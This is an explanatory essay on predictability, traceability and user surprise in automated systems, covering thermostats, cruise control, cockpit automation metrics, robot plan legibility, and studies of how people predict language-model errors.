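# Predictability, traceability and user surprise in automated systems

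## Automatic, automated, autonomous: a distinction that depends on the user

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task by itself once someone has started it. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, self-driving cars and trading software. Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a given machine will do in a given range of situations. Traceability is how well a person can follow the steps from the machine's inputs to its action. User surprise, which researchers who study cockpits call automation surprise, is the moment when a user notices that the system has not behaved as expected.

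All three involve a person as well as a machine, and it matters which person. The user sets the machine its task or works with it. Developers design, build and test it. An overseer watches how it runs and can stop or correct it. A bystander has no part in running it but may be affected by it. These people know different things. When a self-driving car approaches a crossing, its developers may know how the software treats pedestrians in general, the passenger may know little beyond the destination, and the pedestrian at the kerb only wants to know whether this car will stop. The claim that the car is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

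### Three words and three thermostats

People use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, often for the same machine. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the think tank Center for a New American Security, distinguished the terms for the debate on autonomous weapons. He did so first in an article, *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), and a working paper with Michael Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), and most fully in his book *Army of None* (2018). He began by separating three things that "autonomy" can refer to: the task the machine performs, how closely a person supervises it, and how complex it is. These vary independently. A thermostat in an empty house runs unsupervised, yet it may be a very simple machine. The three terms describe different levels of complexity.

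In the book's version, an automatic machine senses something and acts, with very little in between, and its user can easily predict it. An automated machine weighs several inputs before it acts, but a user could trace its workings, "at least in principle". An autonomous machine is sophisticated enough that its workings are less intelligible to the user, who knows what task it should perform but not necessarily how it will do it.

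Thermostats show the progression. With an old mechanical thermostat, the user sets a temperature, and the device switches on the heat or the air conditioning when the room gets too cold or too hot. Anyone who knows the setting and the room temperature can predict what it will do. A programmable thermostat also responds to the day and the time. At the same room temperature, the heating may come on at seven on a Monday morning and stay off at noon, because the user entered a lower target for working hours. A trained user can still predict what the device will do, but needs to know the stored program as well as the inputs.

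Scharre's example of a self-learning thermostat is the Nest, which went on sale in 2011. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, described how the original version worked. Its Auto-Schedule feature generated a schedule from about a week of the user's temperature adjustments and then kept revising it; the manufacturer did not give details of the algorithm. Its Auto-Away feature switched the thermostat to an energy-saving temperature the user had chosen if a motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours.

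Scharre bought a Nest thermostat and put up with some rooms being too warm or too cold while he learned how it worked. His wife had less patience with it. It sometimes changed the temperature against her instructions, and she did not know that it was following other settings he had entered earlier. The night before the couple came home from a summer holiday, Scharre went online and set the thermostat to 70 degrees Fahrenheit (21 °C), but he forgot to turn off Auto-Away. The hallway sensor registered no movement, so the thermostat went back to its "away" setting of 84 (29 °C), and the house was at that temperature when they arrived. Scharre writes that his wife lost trust in the Nest, then corrects this to trust in his ability to use it.

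Auto-Away, not the Nest's learning feature, caused the problem Scharre came home to. He blames the features that made the thermostat "smarter" and also harder for him to anticipate. But as Yang and Newman describe it, Auto-Away amounts to a timer attached to a motion sensor, and Scharre himself says that the thermostat did what its programming prescribed. By his own definitions this looks like automated behaviour, because someone who knew the settings and knew that the hallway was empty could have worked out the result. Scharre did so once he was standing in front of the device, but he had not thought of the rule the night before, when it would have helped. A user can therefore trace a machine's behaviour correctly after the event and still have failed to predict it.

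### Mental models, modes and black boxes

Researchers usually discuss such failures in terms of the user's mental model, meaning what a person believes about how a machine works and what it will do. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found surprisingly few explicit definitions in the literature and proposed defining a mental model by its function, as whatever lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it operates and what it is doing, and predict what it will do later. They conceded that this comes close to a definition of knowledge in general. It also combines explaining and predicting, which may be one reason why people move so easily from "I understand how it works" to "I know what it will do".

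Many people have a false mental model of even the simplest thermostat. Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986) reconstructed two folk theories of the device from interviews with Michigan residents. According to the feedback theory, which heating engineers regard as simplified but essentially correct, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. According to the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting produces heat faster. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory. One of them, whom Kempton calls Bill, said that when he was cold he might turn the thermostat up high to get a lot of hot air fast, and turn it down a little later. But a furnace with only one speed does not warm the room any sooner at a higher setting. A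 later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate models of home heating.

Kempton thought that the valve theory might serve people like Bill very well in day-to-day use. If so, a user can predict a machine well enough for ordinary purposes while being quite wrong about how it works inside. Scharre describes automatic machines as "highly predictable to the human user", but this holds only if the user's model is good enough for the situation. Predictability therefore depends on the user for automatic machines as well as autonomous ones.

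A correct model may still not be enough, because many machines have modes, such as "Away" on the Nest. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode as the system's manner of behaviour, and add that modes are mutually exclusive, so a machine is in only one at a time. Modes matter to the user because the same input can have different effects in different modes.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyzes step by step a bad experience Asaf Degani had with cruise control on a highway. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set it to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles, which overrode the cruise control but did not switch it off. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten it was on. He took his foot off the pedal and let the car coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control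 began controlling the speed again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

Once the driver lifts his foot, either the car keeps slowing down or the cruise control takes over at the set speed. The switches look the same in both cases, and this car had no indicator. Andre and Degani conclude that a driver who does not remember the earlier steps cannot tell which will happen, even with a complete and accurate model of the system. In their analysis, anticipating a machine requires such a model, awareness of the events that change the machine's state, and a way to track its current state. They say a display should show the current state so that users do not have to rely on memory.

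The third term is the black box, which Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses for systems that are not wholly accessible to direct observation. The user sees the inputs and outputs and has to guess at the rest. The same system can be a black box to one person and not to another. The Nest, for example, is one to most households but presumably was not one to the engineers who programmed it. Neural networks get their behaviour from exposure to large sets of data instead of following rules that somebody wrote, and Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, pointed out that their internal structure can be opaque even to their designers. He cited a study of image classifiers that could generally identify objects as well as people can. But when the classifiers were shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, they labelled them as animals or other objects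 with more than 99.6% confidence. Someone who expected the classifiers to make the same mistakes as people would not have predicted these errors.

### A line that moves

Scharre argues in the book that the difference between an automated machine and an autonomous one lies "principally in the mind of the user". An unfamiliar machine feels autonomous because its user lacks a good mental model of it. With experience, the user begins to see the logic behind its behaviour and decides that it was merely automated. In a later interview, Sauer and Scharre (2021), *What degree of human involvement should there be*, he said that people call things "autonomous" when they do not exist yet or seem a bit mysterious, and "automated" once they have seen how they work. By then he thought it largely fruitless to base definitions for the debate over human involvement on a machine's supposed intelligence, and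 preferred to ask which functions it performs on its own.

Alan Turing made much the same observation seventy years before the book, in his report *Intelligent Machinery*. In a passage that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the properties of the object. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence. Two people may therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has "found out the rules of its behaviour". Turing gave the object and the observer equal weight, whereas Scharre, in writing "principally", gives most of the weight to the user.

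The experience of Nest owners supports part of this. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Several participants concluded that the thermostat simply memorised their adjustments, and were disappointed because they had hoped for something more intelligent. One man looked at the schedule after the first week, found it "all over the map" and erased it. He thought he had found the rule the Nest followed, so from then on he made no more than about three adjustments a day.

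But the same man reported, after nine months of use, that the thermostat had stopped updating the schedule once he deleted some temporary settings, and he could not say why. Another participant said in February 2012 that his Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. He had turned the temperature down for a pregnant daughter who was visiting, and the Nest had added the change to its daily schedule. Most of these people were technically skilled and keen on new devices, so lack of aptitude is a poor explanation for the problems. Regular habits seem to have mattered more. Nine participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had steady routines or kept steady temperatures. Eight found that the learning did not work well.

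Experience does not turn every "autonomous" machine into an "automated" one for its user. A device that keeps revising its own schedule may no longer follow the pattern its owner worked out last month, and a neural network may have no short list of rules to discover. Saying that the distinction depends "principally" on the user therefore looks too strong, although it clearly depends partly on what the user knows.

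Scharre also changed how he classified self-driving cars. Scharre and Horowitz listed them as automated in 2015, next to programmable thermostats, and Scharre did so again in 2016, but in *Army of None* he uses a self-driving car to illustrate autonomy. This reflects a change in his criterion more than a change in the cars. In 2015 he reserved "autonomous" for behaviour that nobody could directly predict by inspecting the code, which is a test for a developer. The book's test is whether the user, having given the machine a goal, knows how the machine will pursue it. A car that follows a very large set of rules can be automated by the developer's test and autonomous by the user's. Scharre had said from the start that the categories have no clear boundaries, and in 2016 he mentioned that some people already called goal-directed, rule-based systems autonomous, so the two classifications hardly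 contradict each other. But readers can learn little from the label alone about how predictable a machine is.

The car's behaviour is also hard to predict because it depends on the car's surroundings. A passenger cannot know where the traffic will be or when the lights will change, and so cannot list the car's stops and turns in advance. Scharre remarks that on a closed track with no other vehicles, a programmer could fix every movement beforehand, but such a car would not be very useful. In city traffic, a passenger may not know when the car will next brake but still be quite sure that it will brake for a red light. In a 2016 report, Scharre warns against calling all complex systems "unpredictable". They may behave predictably under most conditions, but nobody can check their behaviour under all of them, so users are unsure where the failures begin.

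### The argument from tracing to oversight

It is tempting to conclude that a machine whose workings people can follow will be easier to foresee, will spring fewer surprises, and will therefore deserve more trust and be easier to oversee. Scharre's writings contain much of the material for this argument, in scattered form. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Tracing a machine's workings lets its user predict what it will do.
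2. A user who can predict a machine meets with fewer surprises.
3. Fewer surprises justify more trust in the machine.
4. Oversight works only as far as the overseer can predict the machine.

Scharre moves from tracing to predicting with the example of a programmable thermostat, whose behavior a trained user should be able to predict from the inputs and the program. Degani's cruise control complicates this step, because a driver who understood its workings perfectly would not have known from that alone which mode the car was in. Surprise also depends on more than poor prediction, although the claim that prediction reduces surprise sounds almost true by definition. The user must have an expectation and notice when the machine departs from it, so a user who expects nothing in particular may never be surprised, even if that user would predict the machine's behavior badly.

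The premise about trust draws a conclusion about the machine from the user's expectations. A thermostat that overheats the house every morning soon stops surprising people, but they shouldn't trust it to keep the house cool. The Nest surprised its owners while working as designed, so it did not obviously deserve to lose their trust. On oversight, Scharre divides effective control into the operator's ability to predict a machine and the ability to correct it. The overseer may also be someone other than the user, with a different mental model and less time to form one, so a machine that its user can predict may still baffle the person whose job is to stop it.

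## Predictability: what a user can foresee, and how to score it

A claim about predictability needs to specify the machine, the person making the prediction, the range of situations, the level of detail, and how far ahead the person has to predict. A passenger can be sure that a self-driving car will stop at a red light without knowing when it will next brake, so naming only the car and the passenger leaves the claim incomplete.

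People who leave some of these out can contradict each other while both are right. An engineer thinking of level flight may call an autopilot predictable because it holds its altitude, while a pilot thinking of the approach to landing calls it unpredictable because it sometimes changes mode there. It also matters how far ahead the user is predicting. Asaf Degani, coasting down the exit ramp having forgotten about his cruise control, could have predicted the next second of his drive correctly and been wrong about the next ten.

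### Reliable, deterministic, accurate, consistent

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) separates reliability, which means seldom failing, from predictability, because a failure can itself be predictable. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Early language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. Everyone knew this, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add numbers of fifty digits or more, so people might reasonably start using them as calculators, but one of these models got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. The later models were better at addition, but their failures were harder to predict.

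A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same state and input. Someone who knows the rules, the state and the input can predict it in principle, but most users know much less than that. Even a random machine can be quite predictable. Nobody can say where a roulette ball will land next, but a casino can forecast the wheel's takings over a year fairly closely, because that forecast needs far less detail.

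Accuracy is how often a machine's output is correct, and consistency is how reliably it gives the same output for the same or equivalent inputs. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is consistent but inaccurate, and anyone who knows about the error can predict its readings perfectly.

Tests of language models often report only accuracy, which can hide inconsistency. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation from July 2026, ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors when they finished the task but failed outright on at least one run. Small changes to the input can also make models inconsistent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared how often models obeyed an instruction with how often they kept obeying it across slightly different versions. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell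 from 96.0% to 88.0%, and the open model Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. A user who had seen Qwen3-32B obey one version would have had little basis for predicting whether it would obey the others.

### Ignorance and chance

A person may fail to predict a machine because they have not seen enough of it, or because its behavior is partly random. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatory. More observation reduces only the epistemic kind.

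*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a mostly epistemic problem in which users do not at first know where a language model has "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers configure many models to be non-deterministic, so a user who gets a wrong answer may get the right one by asking the same question again.

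The two kinds usually occur together. Suppose a program fails at random on one run in twenty. Someone who watches ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures (0.95 to the tenth power), and may conclude that the program never fails. After a thousand runs they will know the failure rate fairly well, but they still won't know whether the next run will fail.

The line between ignorance and chance can also depend on the person. A computer typically shuffles a playlist by calculating the order from a starting number. The order seems random to the listener, but a programmer who knew the starting number and the algorithm could write out the whole list in advance.

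### A metric for the cockpit

Researchers asked for predictability in aviation automation long before anyone asked for it in language models. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, Billings (1991) stated as a principle that automation must be predictable if the human is to remain in command, but he gave no way to measure predictability. He also warned that extremely adaptable automation may be relatively unpredictable in some circumstances.

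*Predictability as a Metric of Automation Complexity* (Hansman and Vakil, 1997) defines predictability as how well an operator can foresee a system's later behaviour. The paper concerns flight management systems, the computers that handle much of an airliner's navigation and flight path. It describes predictability as essentially the complement of how often the system "will 'surprise' an operator". The definition doesn't specify which situations to test or how detailed the operator's predictions should be, so whoever designs the test has to decide.

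The metric's main attraction was that researchers could use it without knowing the system's internal structure. Other measures of complexity, which counted such things as inconsistencies between modes or the terms in a command language, require a well-structured system whose structure is available. Cockpit automation had grown piece by piece, and the training material never gave pilots a global model of it, according to *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000). Researchers can still ask pilots what the aircraft will do next and count the correct answers.

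The later report, from MIT, divides predictability into two components. The operator's component depends on training, competence and experience. The automation's component is how predictable the system would be to an ideal operator who made the best possible use of everything the interface shows. If the display leaves out something that affects what happens next, even an ideal operator will sometimes predict wrongly.

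Vakil and Hansman tested the metric on pocket calculators. An ordinary four-function calculator takes "3 + 5 =" and fills in any numbers the user leaves out. A calculator that uses reverse Polish notation, common among engineers, takes "3 Enter 5 +". It needs more training but responds more consistently. The researchers recruited 22 graduate students in science and engineering, eleven for each type, and asked them to predict the result of every sequence of four keystrokes from a reduced keypad. The students could not check their answers on a calculator. The reverse Polish group got 89.8% right on average, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary calculator group.

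The difference was statistically significant, but it may not be due to the calculators alone. Each student used only the type they knew best, and people who have made the effort to learn reverse Polish notation may know their calculators better. The two groups did not differ significantly in their scores on a standard mathematics test, but that rules out only one possible explanation. Separating the effect of the calculator from that of the user would have required a different design, such as training the same people on both types.

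The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. Students had little trouble predicting most sequences, but nearly all of them failed on the same few. On the ordinary calculator, very few predicted that "4 × = =" gives 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Other errors came from pressing two operators in a row. For example, "5 + − 3 =" gives 2 because the minus replaces the plus. On the reverse Polish calculators, the most common problem was predicting what happened after an invalid keystroke. An overall score of 80% could also have come from errors spread evenly over all the sequences, in which case a designer would not have known what to fix.

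Nobody would type many of the sequences in ordinary use, but the experiment gave them the same weight as sensible sums, which affects the result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, mention calculators as machines that are very unlike people but behave as people expect. That seems right for everyday arithmetic, and it is compatible with graduate students getting one in five four-key sequences wrong, because the experiment covered a different range of situations.

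Vakil and Hansman saw direct parallels in aircraft, where an autoflight system may fill in a target the crew did not have in mind, just as the calculator fills in a missing number. In an incident at Orly in 1994, the crew had followed their guidelines and set the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. When they lowered the flaps too early, the system detected excess speed and pitched the aircraft up towards that altitude.

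They also acknowledged the metric's limits. It gives a wrong prediction about the start of a descent the same weight at 200 feet as at 20,000. An experimenter could weight the predictions by their consequences, but the result would then depend on the weights chosen. Because an aircraft changes continuously, rather than in discrete steps like a calculator, someone has to decide what counts as a separate prediction. Much of what determines an aircraft's next action is also in its environment rather than its current mode.

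### From correct answers to skill

Suppose a user predicts a machine's next action correctly 80% of the time. This sounds good, but if the machine does the same thing on 70% of occasions, someone who always names that action will be right 70% of the time while knowing almost nothing about the machine. A skill score corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining gap the user closes:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

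Here the score is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, which puts the user a third of the way from naive guessing to perfect prediction. A score of zero means the user did no better than the naive guess, and a negative score means they did worse.

A low score is not always the user's fault. If the machine chooses at random, taking one action 70% of the time and another 30%, nobody can expect to predict more than 70% of its actions correctly, and even Vakil and Hansman's perfect operator has a skill of zero. That operator can still give the right probabilities, but scoring them requires a different measure, such as surprisal, which depends on how improbable the person thought the actual outcome was.

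Rare failures cause a worse problem. If a machine fails 1% of the time, someone who always predicts "normal" will be right 99% of the time and foresee none of the failures. The skill score gives this person zero, but it can also badly underrate someone who is better at predicting failures. Suppose a second person watches 1,000 operations, ten of which fail. This person predicts failure 30 times and is right eight times.

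| | Always says "normal" | Looks for signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 1,000 | 990 | 976 |
| Skill score | 0 | −1.4 |
| Failures foreseen | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 22 |

The second person scores worse on both accuracy and skill, but almost anyone would rather have that person in the cockpit if a failure means a crash and a false alarm means a minute's extra checking. For rare, serious failures, it therefore makes more sense to report the share foreseen together with the number of false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a count of correct predictions doesn't measure.

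### Predictable, legible and explicable plans

Researchers who program robots to plan their actions have defined predictability without running a test at all. The formula in Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, applies to a robot that has carried out the first part of a plan in front of an observer who knows its goal:

predictability of the partial plan ∝ 1 / (number of completions the observer thinks possible)

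The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The fewer ways of finishing the observer can imagine, the more predictable the rest of the plan.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf two squares east and two squares north, and can move only east or north. At the start there are six possible routes. If it moves east, three remain. A second move east leaves only one, because the robot then has to go north twice, while a second move north leaves two. A robot designed to be predictable in this sense would start with two moves in the same direction.

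The count depends on the observer's mental model, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot can also move diagonally through a gap between the shelves, and a worker nearby does not know this. After the two moves east, the worker counts one possible route and may confidently step into the robot's way. The formula would still give the partial plan the highest possible score. The score is therefore closer to a measure of perceived predictability, meaning how well the person feels able to predict the machine, than to Hansman and Vakil's metric, which checks predictions against what the machine does. The formula also treats all completions as equally likely, though an observer may have good reason to expect one of them.

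Predictability in this sense applies only when the observer knows the robot's goal. When the observer doesn't, the robot can choose movements that reveal the goal, which is known as legibility. Sreedharan and colleagues trace the early work on both ideas to research on robot motion, beginning with Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013). Suppose the warehouse also has a second shelf, three squares due east of the start. If a robot bound for the original shelf begins with two moves east, a worker who doesn't know its goal can't tell which shelf it is heading for. If it begins by going north, it rules out the second shelf, since it cannot come back south, but three routes to the original shelf remain. The best opening therefore depends on whether the worker is unsure of the goal or of the route.

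A plan's explicability is how close it comes to one the observer would have expected. In an example from the book, a robot takes a detour because an arm sticking out of its side might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour odd, so the plan is inexplicable. It may still be predictable, if after the first few moves there is only one way left to finish it. A plan can also be explicable but unpredictable. When several routes are equally short, an observer would find any of them sensible but cannot say which one the robot will take.

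### A chess engine, and other opponents

A strong chess engine is a good test of the five-term definition. A club player can be practically certain of losing to one but usually cannot predict its next move, so it seems odd to call the engine either predictable or unpredictable without specifying the level of detail. Looking further ahead even makes prediction easier here, because the end of the game is more certain than its next five minutes.

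Both facts follow from the engine being stronger than the player. A player who could regularly foresee the engine's moves could play them too, and would then be about as strong as the engine. Some moves are still easy to foresee, such as an obvious recapture or the only legal move. The result is no longer certain when the engine plays another engine of equal strength.

The skill score is undefined if the engine wins every game, because always predicting "the engine wins" is then right every time, so the baseline is 100% and the formula divides by zero. Someone who has seen only the engine's record and knows no chess can predict the result as well as a grandmaster. Predicting the result is enough for deciding whether to bet against the engine, but it would be little help to someone who had to step in halfway through the game and correct a bad move.

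Predictability helps anyone who wants to exploit a machine, just as predicting a chess engine's moves would help its opponent. A security robot that makes its rounds at fixed times is convenient for the guards, but burglars can plan around it. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to planning against such observers. A robot can choose actions that fit several goals, so that an adversary who sees only part of what it does cannot tell which one it is pursuing. A cleverer adversary might run the robot's planning algorithm on different inputs and compare the results, and the book describes a method meant to withstand this.

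Often a friend and an adversary are both watching, and the robot has to balance what it reveals to one against what it hides from the other. The security robot could make its rounds at random times and send the schedule only to the guards. It would then be predictable to the guards but not to the burglars, which makes sense as a goal only because predictability depends on who is predicting.

### What people expect of language models

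Most users of language models cannot see inside them, and would learn little if they could, so they try a few questions and form an opinion. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from such experience. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

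For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but when they did, the changes followed fairly regular patterns. After training on the data, BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.81 at distinguishing pairs that changed people's estimates from pairs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on whether the earlier answer was correct scored 0.60. BERT predicted that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

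These expectations did not always match what the models could do. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of who was playing where in a football match, then failed on a question with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

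Vafa and colleagues show why this matters with two hypothetical models. One can only do arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But if a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do any mathematics, the user will get more wrong answers from the better model.

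They then compared eight real models, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. With equal weight on right and wrong answers, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. When they weighted wrong answers so heavily that a user would rely on the model only if at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. The evidence for this ranking is thin, though, because all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The fact that all the scores were low seems more informative. With so much weight on errors, the score is close to the average probability people would have given to a model being wrong on the questions it got wrong. For every model, then, people would have given the wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. These results assume that BERT estimates people's beliefs well and that people judge a model from a single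 earlier answer.

Part of the explanation may be that people expect a machine that is good at one task to be good at others, as people often are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

How hard a person would find a task is a reasonable guide to whether a model will fail it, but not a safe one. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how often an average person would fail it. The harder people thought an item was, the more often the models got it wrong, except for BLOOM on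 additions.

Yet the models also failed on items that people thought very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Newer models also declined to answer far less often than older ones, so users lost a useful signal. In a second experiment, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. People made this mistake rarely enough for Zhou and colleagues to speak of a safe operating area only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

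### Predicting newer models

The models in these results are now outdated, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, as the leading models now do. But the problem with easy tasks persisted into the next generation. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions and wrong answer keys from existing tests of simple tasks and checked every remaining error by hand. For most of the tests, these flaws had caused the majority of the apparent errors. Even so, almost every model made real mistakes on almost every test. Older error figures for easy tasks may therefore be too high where they rely on unchecked questions, though this should matter less for the sums in the 2024 study, which Zhou and colleagues generated themselves.

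A user might also ask the model whether it can do the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate, before attempting each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, the probability that they would solve it. Most did better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they could not. The test excluded step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task while estimating its chances. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had less encouraging results with a graduate economics exam. Models rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings were barely related to whether they succeeded.

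Past success on similar tasks can also mislead users. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied models that estimate the probability of facts about individual cases in a dataset. A model that predicted several fields of a dataset well often did badly on another, which would surprise a user who expects abilities to go together. The models were more accurate where they gave more extreme probabilities, which helps somewhat because a user could disregard the other predictions.

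The most ambitious attempt to predict success item by item is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), by a larger team that includes several of the 2024 study's researchers. *Nature* published it in April 2026. The team points out that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test does very little to predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. Their method describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge as well as features such as how unusual a task is. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each item demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The tested model's results on over 16,000 of these items then give its ability on each scale.

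In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail because the task demands more than its ability on the second scale. In practice, the team trained a separate program to predict success from the demands. Across 15 models, it predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of the question, especially on new kinds of task. This makes the models more predictable to anyone who has the program and the ratings, such as a developer deciding which model to send a question to, but it helps the person typing the question only if someone passes the prediction on.

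It is less clear whether ordinary users have become better at predicting the newer models. In the study closest to this question, Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Some participants saw failures on the simplest diagrams, others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable and so lower the bids. Bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five, but they did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents).

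Anthis and colleagues suggest that a machine may not need to fail where a person would, as long as people can see clearly where it does fail. Both failure patterns in this experiment were easy to spot because they were simple and the tasks came in order of difficulty. Real models' errors are usually less regular. Participants also earned ten cents each time they correctly guessed whether the tool would succeed, but the researchers analysed only the bids, so the results don't show whether people could foresee one pattern of failure better than the other.

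## Traceability: following a machine from input to action

The people in these studies judged language models by their answers. Traceability concerns the steps between the question and the answer. Following a machine's steps seems likely to help someone predict what it will do, but how much it helps depends on what "following" means. People use "traceability" for at least three different things.

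### Logic, records and causes

Scharre wrote that a user could trace the workings of an automated machine, such as a programmable thermostat. He meant that a person could follow the machine's decision logic.

By traceability, auditors and software engineers usually mean records. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which someone can establish relationships between such things as requirements, parts of the system and tests. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition closer to everyday use, which is being able to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. It also mentions that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, says the records should also show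 how people built the system and for what purpose, so that a reader can see why it behaves as it does. *Decision Provenance* (2018) extends the records to data that passes between organisations, including who supplied it, who received it and what they did to it.

Nobody wrote down the logic of a trained neural network, and an ordinary log of its inputs and outputs does not contain it. Researchers therefore trace the cause of a particular output by looking for the internal parts that led to it and altering those parts to see whether the output changes.

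Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan. If the program adds up points for income and debts, the applicant can follow the calculation by hand. The bank's records may show which version of the program ran, which credit agency supplied the data and who set the pass mark. If the program is a neural network, the bank may have all these records and still need a causal trace to explain how the figures led to a refusal.

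### Transparent, explainable, understandable

Policy documents often treat traceability as part of a broader idea, such as transparency. An EU expert group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limitations, according to *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging. In a looser sense, a system is transparent if people can inspect it, even if they can't follow how it works. An engineer can read every number in a neural network, for example. Mihály Héder points out that "black box" is therefore an odd name for a neural network, since people can see inside it but don't understand what they see. Philosophers call this lack of understanding epistemic opacity.

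A system is explainable if someone can give an account of its output that the audience will understand. A good explanation usually leaves out most of the steps. "Your income was too low" may be the right thing to tell a loan applicant even if the program did a hundred other calculations. A complete trace, on the other hand, may be a list of several million multiplications, which wouldn't help anyone understand the output.

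Understandability concerns the reasons for a system's behaviour. Holland Michel (2020) pairs it with predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In this account, an AI system should do what people expect, and do it "for intelligible reasons". A system can meet either demand and fail the other. A person can also follow a procedure without understanding the reasons for it, as many people do when they fill in a tax form line by line.

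### Tracing forward and tracing back

Forward tracing means working out what a machine will do before it acts. Backward tracing means working out what caused something it has already done. Scharre correctly traced his overheated house back to the Auto-Away setting, but the night before, he had not worked out what that setting would do.

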